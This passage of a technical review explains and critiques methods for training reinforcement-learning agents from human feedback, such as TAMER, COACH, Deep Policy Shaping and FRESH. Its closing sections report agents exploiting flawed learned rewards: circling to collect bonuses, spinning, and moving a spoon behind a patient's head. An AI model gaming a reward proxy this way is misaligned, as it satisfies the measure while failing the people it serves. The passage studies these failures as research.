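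The game suits this kind of training because a person can easily judge a throw that is hard to make. But it is only one game, with few important decisions, and Warnell and colleagues chose most settings by intuition because human training sessions are expensive. The network predicts a rating, whereas Deep Policy Shaping estimates the probability that an action is optimal. Deep TAMER also doesn't use the game's score, which DQN-TAMER later added.

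Nine trainers also tried the original, linear TAMER on the same images, and their agents failed to learn a useful policy. A linear model of raw pixels has a separate weight for each combination of pixel and action, 204,800 in total. If the trainer praises an action while the ball is in one place, the update changes the weights of the pixels the ball covers. When the ball is a little further along, it covers different pixels, so the update affects the prediction only through the background, which looks the same in nearly every state. Although the model shares weights across states, in this respect it generalises little better than a table.

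This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, though, because Deep TAMER differed from the linear version in its network, its error function and its reuse of old labels.

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the whole picture, so it may drop a small object that matters a great deal to the trainer. It has also been trained only on screens from random play. In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) train the encoder while the agent learns from a person's corrections, such as "steer more to the left", rather than in a separate stage. The agent freezes the encoder while the reconstructed images are accurate and resumes training it when they are not, which tends to happen when the agent reaches an unfamiliar part of the task.

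### When the trainer's standards change

A feedback model treats all its labels as samples of one fixed function. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on certain cells. The dog's behaviour was actually scripted. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third every group saw the same "alright" route.

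People judged the first step of that third episode on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People therefore praised the same action in the same state when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. Fatigue can't explain this difference, although it can make people give less feedback over time.

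MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 5 and 10, and that these don't change as the agent learns. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +3. Once the agent learns to take the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is −5. The best action's advantage also shrinks to about zero, which would explain why people stop praising an agent that already does the right thing.

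With this kind of feedback, a model that predicts ratings can make a praised action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. If the model had predicted, say, 4 for staying and 2 for moving, a single reward of 1 would have pulled the prediction for staying towards 1 and eventually below 2, so the robot would have switched to moving.

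Their alternative, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), doesn't predict feedback at all. It uses each signal f to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The policy's parameters are shared between states, so the change also carries over to states without labels. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. Bahrpeyma therefore classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the reward, and COACH as one that guides policy learning.

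One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. But the robot's camera features were designed by hand, so the experiment didn't test learning from raw images.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to raw images from the game Minecraft. They first trained an autoencoder, as in Deep TAMER. Theirs learned from 10,000 images of random behaviour and compressed each 84 × 84-pixel colour image to 100 numbers. A small network then turned these numbers into a probability for each of three actions: move forward, rotate left or rotate right.

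Each human signal ends a window of up to ten steps. The most recent step gets full credit, the one before it 35%, the one before that about 12%, and so on. The agent stores the whole window and trains on it repeatedly, so it needs fewer labels. But by the time the agent reuses a window, its policy has changed, and the trainer might now judge the same behaviour differently.

Deep COACH corrects for part of this by multiplying each stored step's contribution by

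$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the agent took an action with a probability of 0.8 and would now take it with a probability of 0.2, the old step counts a quarter as much. The ratio changes the weight of an old label but never its sign, so in the example with three actions, praise for the middle action would still push the agent towards it after the trainer had started to disapprove. Arumugam and colleagues also acknowledge that the correction assumes the agent chooses actions randomly, whereas their agent always takes the most probable one so that trainers can follow its behaviour.

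The update also includes a term that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close together. This keeps the agent responsive, because a few feedback signals are then enough to change which action is most probable.

In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. In the other, it had to keep walking clockwise around the walls. Deep COACH learned both within 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals, about a tenth as many as a Bowling session produced. But the tasks were different, and the two trainers had written the paper and knew how the algorithm worked. They left tests with ordinary users to later research.

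Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On the patrol, it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also forgot things it had learned, but it usually recovered after a few more updates.

The original COACH, with a linear policy, failed even though it received the same 100 compressed numbers as input. It sometimes reached the block, but in other episodes it repeated a single action, and feedback could not change this. Compressing the images was therefore not enough. The linear version also lacked the replay buffer and the term that kept the policy flexible, so this comparison doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

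### How many labels does the theory require?

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a limit on the number of questions that an agent has to ask. Their agent first explores without any rewards and records what it sees. It then selects some of the recorded state-action pairs and asks a person whether each one is good or bad. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most on the order of

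$$\frac{T\,D^2}{m^2}$$

T is the number of steps in an episode, and it appears because the method learns a separate function for each step. D measures the complexity of the functions the agent considers. For a linear model, it is on the order of k, the number of features. The margin m is how far the trainer's chance of being right is above 50%. A trainer who is always at least 80% likely to be right has a margin of 0.3. One who is 55% likely to be right has a margin of 0.05, which makes the limit 36 times as high as for the first trainer.

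For general functions, D depends partly on the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which the feedback on each pair can't be determined from the feedback on the pairs before it. In the two-feature example, exact feedback on A and B would determine the feedback on every other pair, so the list ends after two. The list for a feedback table is as long as the table, because no entry determines any other.

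The agent uses the same idea to choose its questions. It finds the state-action pair on which any two functions that could still fit disagree most, adds that pair to its list and repeats. In a small simulation, about 70 questions chosen this way produced a policy as good as one that took about 200 questions chosen without this method.

The limit on the number of labels does not depend on the number of states or on how accurate the final policy must be. Doubling the number of features only quadruples the limit. If the agent assumed only that feedback changes smoothly, the number of labels could grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

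The saving depends on strong assumptions. The most important is realisability, which means that one of the functions the agent considers matches the trainer's answers exactly. A linear model of raw Bowling pixels would presumably violate this, so the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also assumes that the trainer answers with a fixed probability for each pair and makes independent mistakes, which conflicts with the finding that people judge an agent relative to its current behaviour.

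The guarantee for the final policy covers only tasks with a finite number of states or with dynamics that are linear in known, non-negative features. Kong and Yang's list of function classes with a bounded eluder dimension includes linear functions, generalised linear functions and polynomials of limited degree, but not deep neural networks. The result limits only the human's work, so the agent's own exploration still grows with the complexity of the environment and the required accuracy.

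For these reasons, the theory can't explain why Deep TAMER needed about 1,000 feedback signals, or predict how many another game would need. Also, in real-time training, the trainer reacts to whatever happens on the screen, rather than to questions the agent chooses.

### Continuous ratings and a stand-in for the trainer

Most experiments of this kind had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. While they watched, participants moved a mouse over a scale instead of pressing buttons, which gave the agent a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. The system shifted the ratings back by a fixed one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then added them to the task's own reward.

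While the person was giving ratings, a neural network learned to predict them from the agent's state and action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. To keep the network from memorising its examples, Zhang and colleagues set aside one in five of the agent's runs and ended training when the network's predictions on those runs stopped improving.

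Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three games with image inputs: a version of Bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. In Bowling, all methods did about equally well. In the two maze games, agents trained with human ratings had success rates up to 30% higher than the same learner without them, and reached the same level in half the training time. They also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. That comparison favours GUIDE somewhat, because its agent also learned from the task's rewards.

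People who did better on a set of short cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, generally trained better agents.

With 50 trainers, this study provides much stronger evidence for human ratings than the earlier studies, but its evidence for the model that replaced the trainers is weaker. Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's predictions for some runs it hadn't seen to show that it generalises, but they didn't report how large the errors were. The agents kept improving after the trainers left, but they were still receiving the task's rewards, so the improvement doesn't show how good the predicted ratings were. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps this two-stage design but turns the ratings into comparisons between pieces of behaviour.

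### Feedback that contains more information

Another way to need fewer labels is to learn more from each one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does this for language models, which receive a written critique of each answer. A critique can identify the mistake, which a single score can't. During training, the model also learns to predict the critique.

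In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a network learns from feedback given to robots, such as "more to the left", to predict the correction for any state and action. When the agent proposes an action, the network adjusts it repeatedly until the changes become very small. These adjustments can produce actions unlike any that the trainer has judged, so Schiavi and colleagues collect further labels on the adjusted actions when they adapt an existing policy.

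Researchers tested such a model on a simulated billiards game and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot's state included about 270 distance readings from a laser scanner. A grid with only two bins per reading would have about 2²⁷⁰ cells, but 350 to 500 labels were enough to guide the robot's learning. Matching this performance with simple right-or-wrong labels took almost ten times as many labels for the robot and five times as many for billiards.

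Programs gave the feedback in those comparisons. In a final test, the researchers themselves provided 500 labels in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

Schiavi and colleagues also tested the limits of this method. When they rotated the scanner's readings by 15 degrees, the robot's success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. They then moved the robot to a simulated building with doorways and narrow corridors, unlike anything in its training. Without help, it reached the goal in 68% of attempts. When the feedback model corrected its actions, with no limit on the size of its corrections, the success rate fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program that could change the robot's actions just as freely raised the success rate to 93%, so good corrections existed,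 but the feedback model had not learned to predict them.

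## Can a network learn the probability that Advise computes?

A neural network can approximately learn the probability that Advise computes if the trainer gives enough labels. Wei and colleagues' method, Deep Policy Shaping, trains a network to estimate how likely each action is to be optimal in any state, labelled or not. In simulation, with a trainer who made no mistakes, the method clearly beat an agent without a trainer. But when labels are few, its estimates can differ greatly from those of Advise. There is also little evidence so far that its way of handling a trainer's mistakes helps.

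### How Deep Policy Shaping works

The network takes the state as input and has one output per action. Each output is a number y between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the action is optimal. The outputs don't have to add up to 1, because Wei and colleagues assume that any number of actions in a state can be optimal, as in the general version of Advise.

Let h be the trainer's label, 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". An ordinary classifier would learn to predict the labels, mistakes included. Deep Policy Shaping treats the truth about the action as a hidden variable, which each label reports correctly with probability C. If the network's estimate is y, the probability of the label is

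$$L(y \mid h) = y\,C^{h}(1-C)^{1-h} + (1-y)\,C^{1-h}(1-C)^{h}$$

With C = 0.8, the likelihood L is 0.2 + 0.6y for a "right" label and 0.8 − 0.6y for a "wrong" one. Even if the network gives an action probability 1 of being optimal, a "wrong" label has probability 0.2. Training minimises the loss, −log L. At C = 1, this is the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers, and at C = 0.5 it is the same for every y, so the labels do not change the network.

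The modified loss limits the effect of a single mistaken label. Suppose the network outputs y = 0.01, meaning that an action is almost certainly bad, and the trainer says "right". The standard loss would be 4.6 and would grow without limit as y approached 0. The modified loss is 1.58 and can't exceed 1.61. It also makes the correction to the network's output about 34 times smaller, measured before the function that squeezes the output between 0 and 1. A mistaken label therefore barely changes what the network has learned from many others, but a correct label also does little to fix an output that is confidently wrong.

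The network has several sets of final layers on top of shared earlier ones, an arrangement meant to improve its estimates of its own uncertainty. Wei and colleagues also worried that it would memorise mistaken labels, so they restrict its outputs to a range that narrows over time:

$$[\,0.5-\beta(t),\; 0.5+\beta(t)\,], \qquad \beta(t) = 0.5\,\alpha^{t}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far and α is a setting just below 1. These are the ranges for the two extreme values of α in their experiments:

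| Step | α = 0.99997 | α = 0.999997 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 0.015 to 0.985 |
| 100,000 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

The agent multiplies the restricted outputs by its own policy and rescales, as Advise does. Once the range has shrunk to 0.475–0.525, the feedback can raise one action's probability relative to another's by at most 11%. The range depends only on the time elapsed, so the feedback's influence fades as fast in a state with many consistent labels as in one with none.

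### Does it match Advise in a single state?

Wei and colleagues state that their loss matches the original method when states are discrete. A "right" label has probability C if y = 1 and 1 − C if y = 0. Advise starts from the same two likelihoods, so Bayes' rule would give the same formula.

Training a network doesn't apply Bayes' rule, however. It looks for the value of y that makes the labels most probable. Neither version of the paper works through an example, but the result is easy to calculate for one action in one state. Let p be the share of its labels that are "right". With C = 0.8, the average loss is

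$$-p\,\log(0.2+0.6y) - (1-p)\,\log(0.8-0.6y)$$

It is lowest when the expected share of "right" labels, 0.2 + 0.6y, equals the actual share. The fitted output is therefore

$$y = \frac{p-0.2}{0.6}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Advise gives different values for most sets of labels:

| Labels on one action | Share "right" | Fitted output | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "right" | 100% | 1 | 0.8 |
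| 2 "right", 1 "wrong" | 67% | 0.778 | 0.8 |
| 5 "right", 5 "wrong" | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 "right", 4 "wrong" | 60% | 0.667 | 0.941 |
| 60 "right", 40 "wrong" | 60% | 0.667 | almost exactly 1 |

So the claim holds for the likelihood of a label but not for the output of a fully trained network. Advise treats all labels on a state-action pair as evidence about one fixed truth, so more labels make its estimate more certain. The network's loss is a sum over single labels, as if the truth were drawn again for each one. The trained network's output therefore depends on the proportion of "right" labels, and is the same for ten labels as for a hundred with the same proportion.

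The two methods even respond to C in opposite ways. For six "right" labels and four "wrong" ones:

| Assumed consistency C | Fitted output | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.692 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.988 |

With C = 0.6, a trainer praises an optimal action 60% of the time on average, so the best fit is that the action is always optimal. Advise computes a less extreme probability because ten labels from such a trainer could easily come out this way by chance.

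With unlimited labels on one pair, the two methods agree. If the action is optimal, 80% of its labels are "right", and both estimates approach 1. Fitting a proportion can be an advantage when the network can't tell similar states apart. In the earlier example of a grid cell where pushing right was best on 60% of visits, Advise gave a probability near 1 that it was always best. The network's fitted output would be 0.667, which is much closer to the true 60%.

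Isolated labels cause the biggest problem, and most labels that a trainer gives in a continuous space are isolated. One mistaken "wrong" label pulls the fitted output to 0, whereas Advise would give 0.2. Multiplying the agent's policy by 0 would rule the action out, and no later label could correct the mistake, because the trainer labels only actions that the agent takes.

In practice, the network's output won't go that far, because labels on other states also affect it, a penalty on large weights limits it, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Starting from y = 0.5, the first correction is proportional to 2C − 1, so a label from a trainer with C = 0.6 moves the output a fifth as far as one from a perfect trainer. A lightly trained network therefore responds less to labels from unreliable trainers, as Advise does, while a heavily trained one may not.

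### DQN-TAMER, the closest earlier method

Wei and colleagues compared their method with DQN-TAMER, the closest one they knew of. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns Q-values from the task's rewards. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined one with Deep TAMER's model of human feedback, so that the agent could keep learning after its trainer left. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

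$$\alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

The first network, Q̂, estimates future reward, and the second, Ĥ, predicts the trainer's label (+1 or −1). Both weights start at 1. The weight on human feedback shrinks by 0.01% per step, reaching 0.37 after 10,000 steps.

Ĥ minimises the squared error, so for a single action in a single state it converges to the average label, 2p − 1. With six "right" labels and four "wrong" ones, p is 0.6 and the average is 0.2. Deep Policy Shaping computes 0.667 from the same p. In this simple case, using C only rescales the values, so the two methods rank a state's actions in the same order unless the cut-off creates ties.

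DQN-TAMER and Deep Policy Shaping differ more in how feedback affects the agent's choice. In DQN-TAMER, an advantage of 0.2 in predicted feedback determines the choice if the Q-values differ by 0.1, but has little effect if they differ by 10. The designer must therefore choose weights that suit the size of the task's rewards. Deep Policy Shaping multiplies probabilities, which are always on the same scale.

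Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER in an 8 × 8 maze and in a game where a taxi collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. A simulated trainer praised moves that shortened the distance to the goal. Its labels could arrive up to two steps late, and in some tests the trainer stopped giving them after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER did better than a plain DQN and Deep TAMER. Adding the labels to the reward helped a DQN only when they arrived without delay. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to get through a maze with a person's facial expressions as feedback, although the software misread about 15% of them.

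These results provide little evidence about states that received no feedback. When the agent knew its coordinates, the maze had at most 64 states, few enough for a table. A review, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), describes the improvement over the two baselines as slight. It also questions whether labels based on distance represent human feedback, which tends to be too positive and to change over time.

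### The test on a simulated arm

Wei and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its tip to a target. At each step, the agent chose one of five actions, turning either joint in either direction or doing nothing. It received a reward of 1 when the tip was within 0.015 units of the target and 0 otherwise, and each episode lasted 50 steps. The state is continuous, but it has far fewer dimensions than an image.

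The trainer was a DQN that had already learned the task. It labelled an action "right" if the action's Q-value was within 2.5% of the highest. Several actions could pass this test, because a single push may make little difference to the final result. The trainer gave a label every ten steps until step 10,000, or about 1,000 labels over 200 episodes. This is roughly as many as a person gave in a 15-minute session of Bowling. In separate runs, 100%, 75% or 60% of the labels were correct, and Deep Policy Shaping always received the true accuracy as C.

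The main comparison averaged 100 randomly chosen settings for each feedback method, with one run per setting. The settings varied the feedback network's learning rate, the penalty on large weights and α. This is a sensible test, because a designer can't ask a person to repeat the same training session for every setting. A second comparison picked the best of ten random settings for each method, averaging ten runs per setting. The score is the area under the learning curve, which is higher if an agent learns faster or reaches a better policy:

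| Correct labels | Settings | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | Plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | average of 100 | 15.76 million | 14.20 million | 13.55 million |
| 75% | average of 100 | 14.14 million | 13.63 million | 13.55 million |
| 60% | average of 100 | 13.33 million | 12.71 million | 13.55 million |
| 100% | best of 10 | 18.24 million | 16.93 million | 13.55 million |
| 75% | best of 10 | 15.64 million | 13.69 million | 13.55 million |
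| 60% | best of 10 | 14.40 million | 15.02 million | 13.55 million |

With perfect labels and average settings, Deep Policy Shaping scored 16% higher than the plain DQN and 11% higher than DQN-TAMER. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.005), meaning they would rarely occur by chance if the methods were equally good. With 75% correct labels, its 4% gain over the plain DQN was not significant (p = 0.07), and neither was its lead over DQN-TAMER (p = 0.13). With 60% correct labels, Deep Policy Shaping did about as well as the plain DQN, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the plain DQN, by 6% (p < 0.01). The two feedback methods didn't differ significantly (p = 0.06).

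Deep Policy Shaping's only significant lead over DQN-TAMER in the main comparison therefore came with perfect labels (C = 1). But its loss is then the standard one, so the noise model can't explain that lead. The cause must be another difference between the methods, such as multiplying probabilities instead of adding scores.

The best evidence for the noise model is the second comparison with 75% correct labels, where Deep Policy Shaping beat DQN-TAMER by 14% (p < 0.05). But these results are less reliable, because the best of ten averages usually looks good partly by luck, and the plain DQN had only one setting. DQN-TAMER's best score was also higher with 60% correct labels than with 75%, which is hard to explain except by chance. In the 75% case, the overall test across the three methods was not significant (p = 0.054), even though two of the pairwise tests were.

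The agent's exploration method probably increased the benefit of feedback. The agent chose actions by a Boltzmann policy, in which a higher temperature makes choices more random. The temperature started at 100 and was still 67 when the labels stopped. At those temperatures, an action whose Q-value is 10 points higher than another's is only 11% to 16% more likely to be chosen. The plain DQN therefore acted almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, while in Deep Policy Shaping the feedback network had the most influence on which actions were chosen. A DQN that explored more efficiently might have narrowed the gap.

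The same rule may have handicapped DQN-TAMER. Wei and colleagues say they used Boltzmann exploration in all their experiments, but they don't say how they combined it with DQN-TAMER's weighted sum. If they applied it to that sum, raising an action's predicted feedback from −1 to +1 would have made the action only about 3% more likely at a temperature of 67.

### What the experiment leaves out

Wei and colleagues didn't test a feedback table, but the plain DQN is a reasonable substitute for one that requires exact matches. Compared with such a table, the 16% gain with perfect labels is roughly how much generalising helped in this task. The gain doesn't show that a network beats a table that groups similar states, which could have performed well on a task with so few measurements.

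No people took part either, and the simulated mistakes were simpler than real ones. Every label had the same chance of being wrong, whatever the state and whether the action was good or bad. *Training Convolutional Networks*, a 2014 paper on learning from noisy image labels, says it is more realistic to let the error rate depend on the true answer. A model of trainers who tend to be too positive would need two rates, one for wrongly praising a bad action and one for wrongly criticising a good one. If a trainer praised 40% of bad actions, a network that assumed C = 0.8 would settle at a probability of 0.33 for those actions instead of 0.

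Even two rates may not be enough. *Pref-GUIDE* examined the ratings of 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. Some of this variation may come from changing standards rather than random slips, and a single C can't separate the two.

The most practical gap is that Deep Policy Shaping was given the correct value of C, the trainer's consistency. C. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this value is unavailable in practice and leave the case of a wrong C to future work. Tests of tabular Advise suggest that a wrong C matters. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agents that assumed C = 0.8 did poorly when the trainer's true consistency was 0.6 or less, while agents that estimated C did well throughout.

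A network can't easily estimate C from the labels alone. If 60% of an action's labels are "right", the trainer's C could be 0.6 with the action always optimal, or 0.8 with the action optimal in two thirds of the states that look alike to the network. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so the agent needs other evidence, such as the rewards it receives or a few labels known to be correct.

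Research on image classification has faced the same difficulty. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes forward correction, which converts the network's prediction into the label expected from a noisy source and compares it with the actual label. Deep Policy Shaping's loss is a two-class version of this. The paper proves that the method finds the best classifier, but only in the limit of infinite data, and stresses that good results depend on a good estimate of the noise. On a dataset with 100 classes and 500 images in each, poor estimates removed most of the benefit when many labels were wrong. A trainer who gives 1,000 labels provides far less data.

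### Few direct successors

Few researchers seem to have built directly on Deep Policy Shaping. Bahrpeyma's 2026 classification of human shaping methods gives TAMER, Deep TAMER, the original policy shaping and COACH as examples, but not Deep Policy Shaping. Most later work has addressed either mistaken labels or generalisation, but not both.

In *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (2023), Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, two of Deep Policy Shaping's three inventors, introduced CLEAR, which filters out incorrect feedback, using the task's rewards to help identify it. In the abstract, they criticise methods that need to know each teacher's skill in advance, as Deep Policy Shaping does.

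*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) combines filtering with a network that generalises. Its agent has no access to the task's rewards. A classifier first learns to predict feedback from a few dozen labels that are known to be correct. If 30% of later labels are wrong, the agent keeps the 70% that best fit the classifier's predictions, reverses some of those that fit worst, and trains its policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes between correcting the loss, as Deep Policy Shaping does, and adjusting the labels, which is closer to what *CANDERE-COACH* does.

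On Cart Pole with 30% wrong labels, the agent learned well, while Deep COACH was highly unstable with the same number of labels. The classifier had to keep learning, because when Li and colleagues froze it after the initial training, it became worse at detecting wrong labels as the agent reached new states. When it continued to learn, about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. With 40% wrong labels, the method still beat Deep COACH but did not reliably land a simulated spacecraft. The trainer was again a program, the agent was given the share of wrong labels, and the experiments did not include Deep Policy Shaping.

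Tables are also still used. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* applied its extension of Advise to a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The agent asked for labels on the actions it was least sure about. For one virtual adult, it kept blood glucose in the target range for 89% of the training time, compared with 80% when it chose its questions at random and 61% without feedback. Combining this approach with a deep Q-network is still future work.

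## When does generalised feedback mislead the agent?

Generalised feedback can mislead the agent in states unlike the labelled ones. A neural network returns an output for every state, so the agent may follow confident predictions for states where no person gave feedback. A feedback table avoids this problem because it returns the prior where it has no labels, and the agent continues as if it had no trainer. A feedback model can also go wrong if it relies on a feature that merely coincides with good behaviour, if the agent searches hard for whatever scores highest, or if people rate the same behaviour differently at different times. Each problem has a partial remedy, but most remedies need more labels or more knowledge of the task.

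### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Deep Policy Shaping pulls its network's outputs towards 0.5 as time passes, but it does this equally in familiar and unfamiliar states. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) instead estimated how reliable each output was and discarded the unreliable ones. Their trainer watched recordings of an agent playing an Atari game and labelled actions as good or bad. The trainer could also label whole states, answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

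The feedback network has a similar layout to Deep Policy Shaping's, with 20 sets of final layers, called heads. Ten heads predict the best action and ten predict whether the state is good. Each head trains on its own random subset of the labels, so their predictions tend to be similar where labels are plentiful and to differ where labels are scarce. The final prediction comes from the heads' average, and the confidence is one minus their standard deviation.

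If the confidence is high enough, the agent gets a bonus on top of the game's reward: 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state that the network predicts is good. Otherwise the bonus is zero and the agent learns from the game alone, as it would with an empty table entry. Early in training, such bonuses can lead an agent to go round in circles collecting them, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that offset the bonus whenever the screen barely changed.

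The trainer gave 500 labels on random play in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, then reviewed more recordings every 30 episodes. Over five runs, the agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21% more than a human expert. The best of three standard deep reinforcement learning methods had reached 70.5. The closest earlier method, Deep TAMER, had scored about 180 without using the game's reward, so the agent's lead was small. In Skiing, where the player learns only at the end how many gates counted, the agent matched the expert's score of −4,400.

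Xiao and colleagues reused the Bowling labels to test the parts of the design. With one head instead of ten per type of label, the agent scored below the human expert and its results varied more. Five or 20 heads also did worse than ten. But a single head has no spread, which the filter needs, so the one-head test can't separate the benefit of averaging from that of rejecting outputs. A second test kept the ten heads and varied the filter's thresholds. The best setting rejected about 3% of the action predictions and 15% of the state predictions. Accepting everything did worse, and so did rejecting 15% of the action predictions. The filter therefore helps only within a narrow range of thresholds, which the designer has to find by trial.

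The confidence formula for actions also has a flaw. It takes the standard deviation of the actions' index numbers, which are arbitrary. Suppose Bowling's actions have the numbers 0 for doing nothing, 1 for up, 2 for down and 3 for fire. The best threshold accepted a prediction if the standard deviation was below 1:

| Votes of the ten heads | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for up, 5 for down | 0.53 | accepted |
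| 8 for doing nothing, 2 for fire | 1.26 | rejected |

The filter accepts an even split between opposite moves and rejects a clear majority. Renumbering the actions would change both results, even if each head still chose the same action. Measuring agreement by the share of heads that choose the most common action would avoid this problem.

### Gaussian processes return to the prior

A Gaussian process falls back on the prior by construction. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are linked. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, used Gaussian processes to learn from a trainer who tells the agent to increase or decrease its action. They modelled the feedback with the squared-exponential kernel:

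$$k(s,s') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The length-scale l sets how far a label reaches, and σ is the model's uncertainty before any labels arrive. With σ = 1, a prior average of zero and no noise in the labels, a single label of +1 has this effect:

| Distance from the label | Predicted feedback | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.607 | 0.795 |
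| 2 length-scales | 0.135 | 0.991 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.011 | almost 1 |

Three length-scales from the nearest feedback, the model's prediction and uncertainty have both almost returned to the prior. For predicted feedback, a prior of zero means no opinion. Wout and colleagues also modelled the policy as a Gaussian process with a prior of zero, but in a policy, zero is a specific action, such as applying no force, and it may be the wrong one.

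The method makes larger corrections when the uncertainty is higher, so early corrections change the action a lot and later ones refine it. In simulation, the agent learned Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, faster than with an older correction method that relies on hand-designed features. It did so whether none, 10% or 20% of the corrections were wrong. When four people trained the agents, the two methods did about equally well on Cart Pole, but only the new one learned to land the spacecraft.

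Lunar Lander's state has just eight numbers. In larger state spaces, the kernel brings back the table's original problem, because squared differences add up across measurements. If two states differ by 0.3 length-scales in every measurement, their similarity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.3^2\,d}{2}\right)$$

This is 0.84 with Cart Pole's four measurements, but 0.009 with the simulated ant's 105. A label on one of the two ant states would give the agent almost no information about the other, and the agent would get the uniform answer nearly everywhere.

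Making the length-scale about five times longer would raise the ant's similarity to 0.84 again. But two states that differ by a full original length-scale in a single measurement would then have a similarity of 0.98, even if the right action depends on that measurement. As with the size of a grid's cells, no single length-scale suits every measurement. Wout and colleagues therefore allowed a separate one for each. These can be chosen by the trainer, who must then know which measurements matter, or set from the spread of the data, which assumes that all of them matter equally.

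### Features that only coincide with good behaviour

A model can be accurate on new examples of familiar behaviour and still have learned the wrong rule. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with labels that said which of two recorded runs was better. A reward model, a network that scores each step, learned to give the better run the higher total. An agent then learned to maximise that score. A program supplied 52,326 flawless comparisons per task:

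| Task for a simulated robot | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all recorded runs of the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position therefore shrank together, and the model learned to reward a lower signed difference. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with good runs, and the robot learned to spin. The reward models gave these failures higher scores than the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward, so the learned rewards were at fault, not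 the agents' training.

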